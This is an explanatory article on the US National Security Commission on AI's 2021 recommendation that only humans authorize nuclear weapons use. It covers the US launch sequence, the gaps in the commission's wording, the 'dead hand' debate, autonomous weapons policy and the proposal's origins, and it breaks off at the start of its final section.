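# The National Security Commission on AI's 2021 recommendation on human control of nuclear use

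## What was the commission, and who can order a US nuclear strike?

In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States declare publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that the Pentagon include the declaration in its next Nuclear Posture Review. It also urged the government to press Russia and China to make the same commitment.

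Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, one of the yearly laws that set US defense policy. According to the preface of its *Final Report*, the commission's task was to make recommendations to the president and Congress on AI and national security. The subjects Congress listed ranged from research funding and the workforce to ethics and the risks of military use. The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* notes that those risks included "escalation dynamics", or how a conflict grows. Nuclear weapons were a small part of the commission's work, and the recommendation on them is one of five in the fourth of the report's sixteen chapters, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.

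The commission had fifteen members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle. The commission had about $10 million and 22 months for its work, judging by the headline of C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), which reported the full membership on 18 January 2019. The commissioners approved their final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to a press release that Datanami published as *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

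The commission had no power over policy. In his signing statement, President Trump called it an "advisory commission" and noted that members of Congress would appoint twelve of its fifteen commissioners (White House, 2018). The commissioners drafted bills and executive orders, and Congress had already written some of their earlier proposals into the defense act for fiscal 2021. But a proposal took effect only if Congress or the executive branch acted on it, and a statement about who may authorize a nuclear strike was up to the president and the Pentagon.

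### From detection to launch

The recommendation concerns one moment in a long chain of events. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, defines nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapon operations through established command lines. This depends on people and on equipment such as satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and radio links. Some estimates put the number of separate systems at about 250, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

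Two demands shape this arrangement: the military must always be able to carry out a president's order, even during an attack, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls this the "always/never" requirement. The two demands conflict because a lock that stops an unauthorized launch can also slow an authorized one.

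Designers built the system with a surprise Soviet missile attack in mind, and a response to one would go through six steps. Much of the public detail comes from former officials and journalists, so the timings are estimates. The fullest recent account is *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists that draws on interviews with Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff.

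1. Sensors detect a launch. The Space Force operates satellites that pick up the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars that track the missile later in its flight. The satellites register a launch almost at once by Knight-Boyle's account, within minutes by that of Cortino and Murphy. The main warning radars stand at five sites in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. They could find a long-range missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started.

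2. Officers combine the data and assess the attack. The information goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Staff compare two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Automated displays show the event, and people confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. The finding that North America is under attack then rests on the sensor data together with the NORAD commander's judgment of whether the data are valid, as the Department of Defense describes it.

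3. Advisers brief the president and set out the options. Normally a conference call would grow upward through the ranks until someone senior asked for the president. In a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably bring the president in immediately. The head of Strategic Command would likely explain the strike options, which planners and lawyers have prepared long before and which a military aide carries in a briefcase, the "football". A former aide likened the simplified list to a Denny's breakfast menu. Strategic Command can also build a new option during a crisis, though there would be time only for a small one.

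4. The president decides and gives the order. He can choose a prepared option, ask for a different one, or wait. Advisers may object, and some may be out of reach; neither fact blocks the order. This step is authorization, and it is the one the commission wanted to reserve for human beings.

5. The command center authenticates the order and sends it. The president proves his identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". (The code unlocks no weapons, contrary to a common belief.) The National Military Command Center then turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly only about 150 characters long, which contains the strike plan, the time of launch and the codes that do unlock them. All this could take one minute.

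6. Crews launch the weapons. They take a sealed card from a safe and check its codes against those in the message. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and a crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough, so six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still go. Land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after the crews get the order, and submarines could be ready in about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after that.

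A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast might take half that. If the president wants to respond before the warheads land, all six steps have to fit into that time. The Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and decide. Knight-Boyle points out that a president might order a launch before ground radars can provide the confirmation that step 2 depends on.

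The president does not have to move that fast. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* notes that current policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate afterwards, though that would mean absorbing nuclear explosions on US soil. How free a president would feel to wait is disputed and has never been tested. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina argue in their book *The Button* that US nuclear posture pushes a president toward launching, because missiles left in their silos would be lost. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of prompt launch reply that the president can always wait for better information and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack.

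A president could also order a strike when no missile is incoming. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes situations in which "the military wakes up the president" from those in which the president wakes up the military. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so a president could begin at step 4, with no warning to assess and far less time pressure. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that in his old post he would have responded to such a call by asking what was happening and whether vital interests were at stake.

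### The president's authority

Only the president can take step 4, whichever way the sequence starts. The Department of Defense states that a decision to employ (use) nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President of the United States". The president needs no agreement from Congress, the cabinet or the generals, and none of them can overrule him. Hersman, Brewer and Claeys (2020) note in *NC3* that the checks on other war powers do not apply to this one, and that some members of Congress have challenged the arrangement since the 1970s.

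Accounts differ on where the president's authority to order a nuclear strike comes from. The Congressional Research Service says it is inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Knight-Boyle describes it as largely a policy tradition, usually justified legally by the constitution. She traces it to Harry Truman, who took control of the bomb in August 1945 after others had done much of the planning for its use, and to a 1948 National Security Council paper that left the decision to the chief executive. The Pentagon reaffirmed the rule in 2024. On either account, the United States already required a human decision before the commission met, and the commission presented its proposal as affirming existing policy.

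Senior officers advise the president and transmit launch orders. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) made the same point, citing the Joint Chiefs' description of the chairman's post, and quoted Kehler's 2017 Senate testimony that only the president can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons.

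One limit is the law of armed conflict, under which an order must meet tests of necessity, proportionality and distinction between military and civilian targets. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The officers who could raise such doubts are those at the command center and probably the head of Strategic Command. The crews at step 6 check whether the order is authentic but are not in a position to judge whether it is wise.

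### Where the United States states its nuclear policy

The commission wanted its declaration in a Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon report, normally written once per administration, that states US nuclear policy and describes the forces behind it. The review is an executive document, not a statute, so a later administration can replace it. It also does not direct the forces. The Department of Defense lists it among the papers that describe policy and strategy, separately from the presidential guidance that sets objectives for nuclear planning. However, a review can lead to new guidance. Weaver recalled that after the 2018 review, the secretary of defense recommended new presidential guidance because the review had departed from the previous review.

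An administration can also skip the formal review. In 2026 the Pentagon chose to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The most recent formal review is therefore the Biden administration's, from late 2022.

A government's declaratory policy is what it says in public about when and how it would use its nuclear weapons. The central US statement is that the country would consider using them only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported that two senior officials confirmed in August 2026 that declaratory policy would not change under the review then in progress. A declaration can reassure or deter other governments, but they have to judge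 for themselves whether practice matches it. US declaratory policy is mostly about the circumstances of nuclear use, and the commission's proposal would have added a sentence about who makes the decision.

Officials often call that idea keeping a "human in the loop", a phrase the 2022 review used. It means that a process cannot go past a given step unless a person acts. The phrase means little unless the step is named. In the US sequence, a commander judges the warning at step 2, the president decides at step 4 and crews turn keys at step 6, so a country could automate one of these steps and still truthfully claim to have a human in the loop at another.

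A "dead hand" is a system that would launch nuclear retaliation automatically, or nearly so, if an attack had destroyed the leadership. A country might build one for fear that a first strike would leave nobody able to give or pass on an order. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited public reports that Russia had once installed such a system. The United States has instead prepared for the loss of its command centers with crewed aircraft. If the centers in the Pentagon and Nebraska were destroyed, control could pass to the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command post, or to the E-6B, whose crew can relay a president's order to submarines and bombers and launch land-based missiles from the air.

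## What exactly did the commission ask for?

The recommendation takes up two paragraphs and four endnotes in chapter 4 of the final report. In them the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked the US government to do four things:

1. State clearly and publicly that only humans may decide to authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that no "AI-enabled or autonomous system" may do so.
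2. Include this affirmation in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review.
3. "Actively press" Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to issue similar statements.
4. Mount "a strong international pressure campaign" if Russia and China will not agree.

The commission did not draft the public statement or name the official who should make it. A president could have made it in a speech the next day, before any review came out. The commission described the statement as an affirmation of "existing U.S. policy". Its evidence for that policy was the sentence about the president's "explicit authorization", taken from the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020). That sentence requires a president's approval and so rules out machines only by implication. The handbook is also a weak authority, since the office that publishes it calls it an unofficial guide, "neither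 authoritative nor directive", and refers readers to statutes and directives for definitive rules. The commission wrote that its statement would "cement and highlight" the policy. A posture review can highlight a policy but hardly cement one, because it does not bind later administrations.

The requests to other countries are less specific. The recommendation's heading names only Russia and China, but the text below it adds all other states with nuclear weapons. The commission wrote first of "similar statements", which each government could issue alone and in its own words, and then of "joint political commitments", which need a text that everyone accepts. It conceded that nobody could verify such commitments. It also had doubts about Russia and China. For Russia's "dead hand", it cited a 2018 article in The National Interest. It wrote, without giving a source, that China's representatives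 in Track II dialogues (talks between experts who do not speak for their governments) had been "hesitant" to say that China would make an equivalent commitment.

The commission wrote that the pressure campaign should follow if "neither Russia nor China is willing to agree". Taken literally, this requires both to refuse, and the commission did not explain what the United States should do if only one of them did. It probably meant the campaign to follow a refusal by either country, but it did not say so. It also set no date after which silence would count as a refusal. The campaign would condemn the refusal and publicize the two countries' failure to commit to "responsible military uses of AI". The other nuclear-armed states would face pressure to make a statement but no campaign if they declined.

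In endnote 24 the commission admitted that some governments might not be persuaded. A leadership might give machines launch authority because it trusts them more than people to carry out its orders, and a political agreement would probably not change that. The commission wanted the proposal to reassure rivals if they accepted it, but thought it worth making even if they refused, because a refusal would draw attention to "irresponsible and dangerous behavior".

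The shorter versions of the report omit the campaign. The web summary of the chapter by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) keeps the first three requests and ends with the remark that Russia and China might not share US concerns. It also omits the "dead hand" and China's hesitation in the Track II talks. The executive summary lists the nuclear affirmation first among three risk-reduction steps. The campaign was already in the NSCAI's January 2021 draft, in almost the same words.

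### Which steps does the wording cover?

The scope of the proposed statement depends on the verb "authorize", which covers one of the six steps in the US response to a missile attack. The commission addressed some of the other steps in endnote 22, where it wrote that AI "should assist in some aspects" of nuclear command and control. It gave three examples: early warning, early launch detection, and merging data from several sensors.

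| Step | Who or what may do it, under the commission's wording | Basis in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensors detect a launch | Open to AI | Endnote 22: early launch detection |
| 2. Officers combine the data and assess the attack | Combining data is open to AI; no rule on the final judgment | Endnote 22: early warning and sensor fusion |
| 3. Advisers brief the president and set out the options | No rule | None |
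| 4. The president decides and gives the order | Humans only | The recommendation itself |
| 5. The command center authenticates and sends the order | No rule | None |
| 6. Crews launch the weapons | No rule | None |

The commission wanted AI to help assess possible missile launches, because merging data from different sensors might "eliminate false detections". For example, if an infrared satellite detected a burst of heat over a missile field but no radar had detected anything yet, software could compare the signal with data from other sensors and rate it as a probable launch or a probable false alarm.

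The next stage, the warning process, is harder to classify. The Department of Defense divides it into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Surveillance and correlation mean collecting and combining data, and endnote 22 plainly allows AI to help with both. Assessment means estimating how likely it is that an attack is under way, and it includes the NORAD commander's judgment of the data. The commission wanted sensor fusion "to validate single sensor detections", which comes close to that judgment. The word "assist" suggests that a person would still make the judgment, but the commission did not require this. A country could let software declare an attack real and alert the leader, and still keep the pledge as long as the leader gave the order.

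The text does not mention briefing the president. A program could draft strike options for that briefing, rank them and estimate the casualties from each. The commission neither reserved this work for human staff nor listed it among the uses it favored. But it introduced that list with "such as", so the list was not meant to be complete.

The commission's proposed sentence explicitly rules out a machine giving the order to use nuclear weapons, which makes it stricter than the handbook's on that point. But it is looser about which people may give the order, because "only human beings" is a wider group than "the President". If a president ever delegated the authority to order nuclear use, an order from a general who held it would satisfy the commission's wording.

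The recommendation also does not cover what happens after the order. Software could check the president's codes and send the message to the forces, and a machine could replace the crews who turn the keys. A pledge about authorization would not prevent a government from removing missile crews, though nothing suggests that the commission wanted this. Elsewhere in the chapter, the commission accepted that for autonomous weapons in general, once a human has authorized an attack, "subsequent steps in the attack sequence can be completed autonomously". It did not discuss whether nuclear weapons should be an exception. The worry in endnote 24 about leaders who trust machines "to execute launch orders" concerns these later steps more than the decision that the pledge would protect.

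The commission asked that a human authorize the use of nuclear weapons, but it did not specify that the human must do so after an attack begins, or for a particular strike. Suppose a leader switches on an automatic "dead hand" system at the start of a crisis. Hours later it detects nuclear explosions, finds that the capital no longer responds, and launches. The commission would presumably have said that no human authorized the strike, because it described the Russian system as one built "to automate nuclear launch authorization". The leader's government could argue that he authorized it when he turned the system on, knowing what it would do.

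The proposed statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the decision to stop. The Biden administration used broader wording in its 2022 review. As the Congressional Research Service quotes it, a human stays in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, which includes work before and after the order.

### The chapter's case for autonomous weapons

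The nuclear recommendation appears in a chapter that mostly defends autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The commission set out four judgments about these weapons before making any recommendations.

The commission first judged that autonomous weapons can comply with the law of armed conflict if they are well designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. Better target recognition might also spare civilians. The commission cited a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties. It rejected a rule that a human must approve every step of an attack, since commanders might then turn to less precise, unguided weapons. How often a human should step in would depend on the setting. A weapon that operates for a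 long time in a city may need fresh authorization more often than one under water or in space, where there are fewer people and conditions are more predictable.

The commission took a similar position on nuclear weapons as on weapons in general: it wanted a human to authorize the attack and was willing to let machines do much of the rest. For nuclear weapons, it also wanted the United States to promise this publicly and to demand the same promise from other countries.

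Second, the commission judged that existing Pentagon procedures are good enough to keep US autonomous weapons safe and lawful. It relied heavily on Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. Under the directive, a weapon's design must leave its users "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, and senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the military fields it.

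The commission found little evidence that US competitors had equally rigorous procedures. Neither Russia nor China had published an equivalent of the directive. Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria. China was exporting armed drones with autonomous functions, including the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. This evidence does not fully support the commission's conclusion, because secret procedures may exist. The commission partly acknowledged this when it wrote that the Russian and Chinese processes "are secret, if they exist at all".

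Its fourth judgment was that the United States should not support a global ban on autonomous weapons. The commission gave three main reasons:

- **Definition.** Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on what they are. A treaty might be too vague to follow, or so broad that it restricted weapons the United States already had.
- **Verification.** Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on its software. Foreign inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and governments would refuse because this could expose their weapons' secrets.
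- **Compliance.** Promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. If US allies joined and the United States did not, their forces would also find it harder to operate together.

Klare (2021) points out in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* that many human rights and arms control advocates do not trust fully autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war at all. Disagreement over a treaty has continued since the commission ended. In November 2026 a UN arms conference again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one because of US and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

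The commission asked Russia and China to promise that a person must give the order to use nuclear weapons, two pages after dismissing their promises about autonomous weapons. Nobody could verify either kind of promise. The nuclear promise differs in that negotiators would not have to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and the United States would not have to stop anything it was already doing. But neither difference makes a Russian or Chinese promise more reliable, so neither supports the commission's argument that an unverifiable pledge "could still be stabilizing."

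### The other four recommendations

The commission left room for agreements limiting particular military AI technologies once countries could verify them, and its remaining recommendations were partly meant to prepare for that.

The commission wanted the United States to discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia in the Strategic Security Dialogue, an existing series of talks between the two governments, and to start a similar dialogue with China. Those talks might lead to an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules of behavior for autonomous military systems and be modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

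The three countries could also agree to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems. Klare describes these as devices that block an escalatory move unless a human approves it. Suppose two enemies' networks of AI-enabled weapons react to each other faster than commanders can follow. A tripwire would halt the automated response at a chosen point until a person approved it. The commission listed nuclear use among the moves that tripwires should block. Tripwires would go further than a pledge because engineers would have to build the restriction into the machines, but the commission did not explain how one would work or how Russia could know that an American tripwire was switched on.

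In a separate recommendation, the commission called AI arms control "currently technically unverifiable" and asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for ways to verify compliance. One idea was for weapons to produce records of their operation that outsiders could authenticate. If a country suspected a violation, international inspectors could spot-check the records without learning everything about how the weapon worked. This would suit a weapon that had already operated, but it is harder to see how it would help with a nuclear launch system, because the record of a real launch would come too late to prevent it.

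The other two recommendations have less to do with nuclear weapons. The commission wanted the United States to develop standards with its allies for building, testing and using autonomous weapons, and to fund research on ways to stop such weapons from spreading or falling under the control of unauthorized users. As a precedent, it noted that the United States had shared permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission, with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The commission was not sure that AI had an equivalent, since a technology that made an AI weapon safer might also make it much more effective.

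NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* lists a separate "Blueprint for Action" for fifteen of the report's sixteen chapters, but none for chapter 4. The commission explained that it had put the specific steps for implementation in the chapter itself because the topic was important. The chapter gives hardly any steps for the nuclear statement. Elsewhere in the report the commission set dates, such as 2025 for the military to be ready to use AI. Here it named one department, Defense, and its only deadline was the next Nuclear Posture Review, whenever that appeared.

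## How did the recommendation arise?

Congress asked the commission to study the risks of military AI, American and foreign, not who should be able to order a nuclear strike. The clause of the mandate that The Cipher Brief quotes lists three subjects under those risks: the law of armed conflict, humanitarian law and escalation dynamics. Only the last leads toward nuclear weapons, since nuclear use is the worst way a conflict between major powers could escalate. The mandate therefore allowed the commission to take up nuclear command, but it did not require a proposal on the subject and does not explain why the commission settled on this one.

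### The debate over an American dead hand

Researchers were already arguing about AI and nuclear war when the commission began work in March 2019. In 2018, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, based on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. Nuclear powers rely on submarines and mobile missiles to survive a first strike, because an enemy cannot find them all. Geist and Lohn worried mainly that if AI could help an enemy track these weapons, or merely seemed able to, their owner might keep its forces on higher alert or plan to fire earlier, making a war by mistake more likely. They were less worried that a machine would launch weapons itself.

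A country with that fear might also want to automate its retaliation. In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed something close to this for the United States in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time a president would have to learn of an attack, decide and respond. They therefore suggested an American "dead hand", an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response chosen in advance.

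Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea the following month. He was one of the military's leading advocates of AI, but he made an exception for nuclear command and control.

The exchange exposed a gap in US policy. Shanahan's answer was clear, but his public remarks did not bind the government, and the official rule on presidential authorization did not mention machines. Lowther and McGiffin could have argued that their system respected the rule, because a president would have approved the responses beforehand.

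This debate may have prompted the recommendation, as the commission published its idea less than two months after Shanahan spoke. But the commission cited neither him nor Lowther and McGiffin when it raised the idea, and the only dead hand system its final chapter mentions is Russia's.

### The interim report of November 2019

NSCAI's *Interim Report* already contains the core of the recommendation. Georgetown University's CSET dates its release to 4 November 2019, almost sixteen months before the final report. The commission wrote that it was considering possible US agreements with China, Russia and other countries on issues where their interests might overlap, such as a ban on letting AI authorize a nuclear launch. It thought technical verification was unlikely but added that "a normative understanding may still be worth exploring."

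The passage was tentative, as the commission said in its preface that it was not yet ready to make final recommendations. The commissioners had agreed more broadly that US diplomacy should be open to cooperating with China and Russia on AI safety and strategic stability, and the nuclear agreement was one example of what that cooperation might cover.

In 2019 the idea appeared in a section on international cooperation, alongside plans for sharing data with allies and making military systems work together. The commission had no position on autonomous weapons at that point, and wrote that it wanted to hear from different sides before trying to reach a consensus on them. In the 2021 final report, it put the nuclear recommendation in a chapter defending those weapons. This order of events suggests that the idea did not originate as a concession to make the defense more acceptable, because the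 commission was considering a nuclear agreement before it had taken a position on autonomous weapons.

The interim report's list of threats includes a second passage on nuclear risk, which closely follows the worry in the RAND study. The commission warned that AI might make it possible to track and target military assets that had previously been invulnerable. States might respond with more aggressive postures, and the incentive to strike first might grow. In an endnote, the commission cited Geist and Lohn, among others, and acknowledged that experts disagreed about how far AI could expose a country's retaliatory forces.

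NSCAI did not connect the two passages, and the proposal in one does not solve the problem in the other. If AI helps a country find enemy submarines, a promise that humans will authorize every launch does not make those submarines harder to find. The commission could have drawn an indirect link, since a government that expects to lose its forces in a first strike has more reason to automate its retaliation. A mutual promise would restrain that dangerous reaction, but the forces would still be vulnerable.

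The nuclear idea was easy to miss in a report of about a hundred pages whose main message was that the military should adopt AI faster. Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons*, published the day after the release, did not mention it. The article focused on the commission's warning that debate over ethics could "paralyze AI development" and noted that the report never used the phrase "human in the loop". It also noted that some commanders were reluctant to trust AI with anything related to nuclear weapons. The commission was considering an international rule of the kind those commanders might have wanted, which the report mentioned about thirty pages after the remark about paralysis.

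### From an agreement to a pledge

Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that the final report was due in October 2020, but it came out in March 2021. In the meantime, the commission published a second interim report, two quarterly memorandums and a series of special papers, according to NSCAI. It also reworked the nuclear proposal sometime between November 2019 and January 2021.

| | Interim report, November 2019 | Final report, March 2021 |
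|---|---|---|
| Form | An agreement between governments | A US statement, then similar statements or joint commitments |
| Rule | No use of AI to authorize a nuclear launch | Only humans may authorize nuclear employment |
| Place in US policy | None proposed | The next Nuclear Posture Review |
| View of Russia and China | There may be a shared interest | Unclear whether they share US concerns |
| If they refuse | Not discussed | An international pressure campaign |
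| Verification | Unlikely | Not possible |

The most important change was that the United States would act first and alone. In 2019 the commission had no alternative to offer if Russia and China were not interested in an agreement. An American official could state US policy without them, and the commission hoped that this would encourage other governments to follow.

The rule became broader. A ban on using AI to authorize a launch would still allow a machine without AI to do so, such as one that fires when a few simple sensors trip and a radio link fails. The final wording covers such machines too, because it reserves the decision for humans and excludes any "AI-enabled or autonomous system". This matters particularly for Russia, since a dead hand could run on fixed rules. The commission did not explain the change, and it may simply have preferred a positive statement to a prohibition.

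NSCAI's tone toward Russia and China also hardened. For China, its evidence came from Track II talks. In 2019 NSCAI had suggested that the United States start by facilitating talks on AI safety between American and Chinese researchers, either unofficial or with some officials present. According to NSCAI, by the time of its final report Chinese experts had actively taken part in several such dialogues on the safety of military AI "over the last year", roughly 2020. It is unknown whether NSCAI's suggestion had anything to do with those talks.

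The commission drew two different lessons from the Track II talks. In one endnote, it treated the Chinese experts' active participation as a possible sign that Beijing wanted formal talks between governments. In the nuclear recommendation, it cited their hesitation over a matching pledge. Both can be true, since a government might be glad to discuss military AI but not want to promise anything about nuclear command.

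But the hesitation is weak evidence of the Chinese government's view, because a Chinese academic who could not speak for Beijing had good reason to hesitate when asked about a nuclear pledge. The commission named no participants, organizers or dates, and did not report what anyone was asked. An outsider cannot tell whether the Chinese side disliked the idea, lacked the authority to answer, or wanted something in return.

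According to the sentence, Chinese participants hesitated over a commitment, so someone must have raised one with them. The idea of a pledge had therefore probably come up with Chinese experts before the commission published its draft in January 2021, though the commission did not say who raised it or whether its own members or staff were present. No document confirms it, but the hesitation may have led the commission to stop relying on an agreement and to add the pressure campaign. That would explain why the shared interest of 2019 had turned into doubt by 2021.

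### Advice from outside

The commission said in its final chapter that it had consulted civil society, academic organizations and government agencies. Some of that advice is public. The commission invited comments in May 2020, and on 30 September three organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced technology replied in a joint letter, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They were the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the University of California's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) in Berkeley, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI).

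The three groups named nuclear command and control among the complex systems in which an AI failure, whether from an accident or an attack, could endanger national security. They wanted "extreme care" in adding AI to such systems and said the first uses should reduce risk, for example by watching for abnormal behavior and alerting staff. They also asked for human oversight of AI systems that control highly destructive weapons, especially nuclear weapons.

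That last request resembles the commission's recommendation but cannot be its origin, because the letter came almost eleven months after the interim report. The letter may have encouraged the commission to keep the idea, or to broaden it from an agreement into a general rule about human authority. Equally, the commission may already have intended to do so.

The commission disagreed with GCRI, FLI and CHAI on related questions. The three groups wanted a new executive order on autonomous weapons that would cover "nuclear destabilization", among other issues, and a State Department study of possible international rules, including a ban. The commission rejected a ban and judged the Pentagon's existing procedures adequate. It was also more enthusiastic about AI in nuclear warning systems than the three groups were about AI in nuclear command generally.

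The commission's view that humans should make the decision and machines should help inform it has a closer parallel in academic work. In December 2019, a month after the interim report, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green posted the paper *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. They argued that countries are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. But they thought that automation, if used well, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis.

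The commission took a similar position on both sides of that balance. It worried about command systems that could set off a nuclear war inadvertently, and it hoped that better sensor fusion would eliminate false alarms. Many specialists held some version of this view, but the resemblance is more significant here because two of the paper's three authors were advising the commission.

### The draft and the final text

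The commission circulated its draft for public comment before releasing the final report on 1 March 2021. At that stage, The Cipher Brief called the nuclear proposal one of the "most dramatic recommendations" but told readers that it should not be their main takeaway. Several footnotes in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) cite web pages last accessed on 15 January, so the commission had at most about six weeks to revise this version.

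The final report left the draft's nuclear passage almost unchanged. In the two paragraphs of the recommendation, it removed one comma and corrected "neither Russia nor China are willing" to "is willing". The draft already contained the request for a statement in the Nuclear Posture Review, the reference to a dead hand and the remark about Track II talks.

The draft chapter lists the same five recommendations as the final version, but introduces them as "four recommendations." The commission corrected this miscount in the final version.

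The commission revised other parts of the chapter, which makes the stability of the nuclear passage more significant. Some changes made its claims more careful. In the draft, it wrote that China had developed autonomous weapons and was "actively proliferating" them. In the final text, it wrote that China was pursuing more autonomy in its military systems and exporting armed drones with autonomous functions. It also added "currently" to its statement that a global ban would not serve US or international security, which left room for a change of mind. It now said that Pentagon officials must review the directive on autonomous weapons every year, rather than "over time" as in the draft.

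The commission had proposed a dialogue with China equivalent to the one with Russia. In the final version, it asked for a "meaningful" dialogue and specified that military, diplomatic and security officials from both sides should take part. It seems to have worried that the talks would exist in name only.

The final chapter also has a new table that matches each recommendation to a danger. For the nuclear pledge, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence identified the danger as states allowing AI to authorize the use of "key strategic weapon systems" and stated the aim as preventing an unintended nuclear conflict. The table lists the pledge among actions for the United States itself, separately from those to take with Russia and China. This fits the shift since 2019, when the whole idea depended on other governments.

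The commissioners had evidently settled the nuclear text by mid-January, but there may still have been objections. Someone may have asked for changes during the comment period and failed to get them, or the commissioners may have argued the matter out in 2020. The unanimous vote on the final report is weak evidence of agreement on this passage, because each commissioner was voting on sixteen chapters at once.

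### Whose idea was it?

The chapter is unsigned, and neither the interim report nor the draft credits the nuclear proposal to anyone. The interim passage has no endnote. The endnotes to the final recommendation cite sources for the existing US policy and for Russia's dead hand, but none for the proposal that governments should promise human control.

Horowitz and Scharre are the most plausible outside influences. NSCAI listed both among its sixteen advisers in November 2019, so they were already advising it when the idea first appeared in the interim report. Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Scharre worked on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Both had written about the danger of AI systems reacting to each other faster than people could intervene. In January 2021 they published *AI and International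 Stability*, a report on confidence-building measures, which are steps short of arms control that lower the risk of unintended war. In it, they discussed human control over nuclear launches as a promise governments could make without giving up much.

The commission cited that report in the same chapter to support its proposal for an "international autonomous incidents agreement", but not for the nuclear pledge. This is only weak evidence that the commission didn't take the pledge directly from the report, since people who give advice in meetings are often not cited.

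Other people could have supplied the idea, including the commissioners, the commission's staff of more than thirty, and advisers such as Elsa Kania, whose work on the Chinese military's use of AI it cited repeatedly. NSCAI also listed RAND, the Joint Staff and the International Committee of the Red Cross among the organizations its staff had consulted by October 2019.

Shanahan's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center is on the same list. It also worked with the commission on one part of the interim report, a model of the workforce the Pentagon would need for AI. The commission stated that the two did not collaborate on the rest of the report, so their work together does not show that Shanahan's views influenced the nuclear passage.

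The January 2021 report by Horowitz and Scharre could have influenced only the later wording of the recommendation, because the commission had published the underlying idea fourteen months earlier. If the idea came from them, they must have contributed it as advisers in 2019, but none of the commission's published texts records what they told it.

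## Would a pledge that costs little reduce the danger?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected its pledge to confirm existing US policy and show that the United States was using military AI responsibly. The commission also expected the pledge to ease rivals' fear of an "AI-enabled, bolt-from-the-blue strike" and thought it might encourage them to make equivalent pledges.

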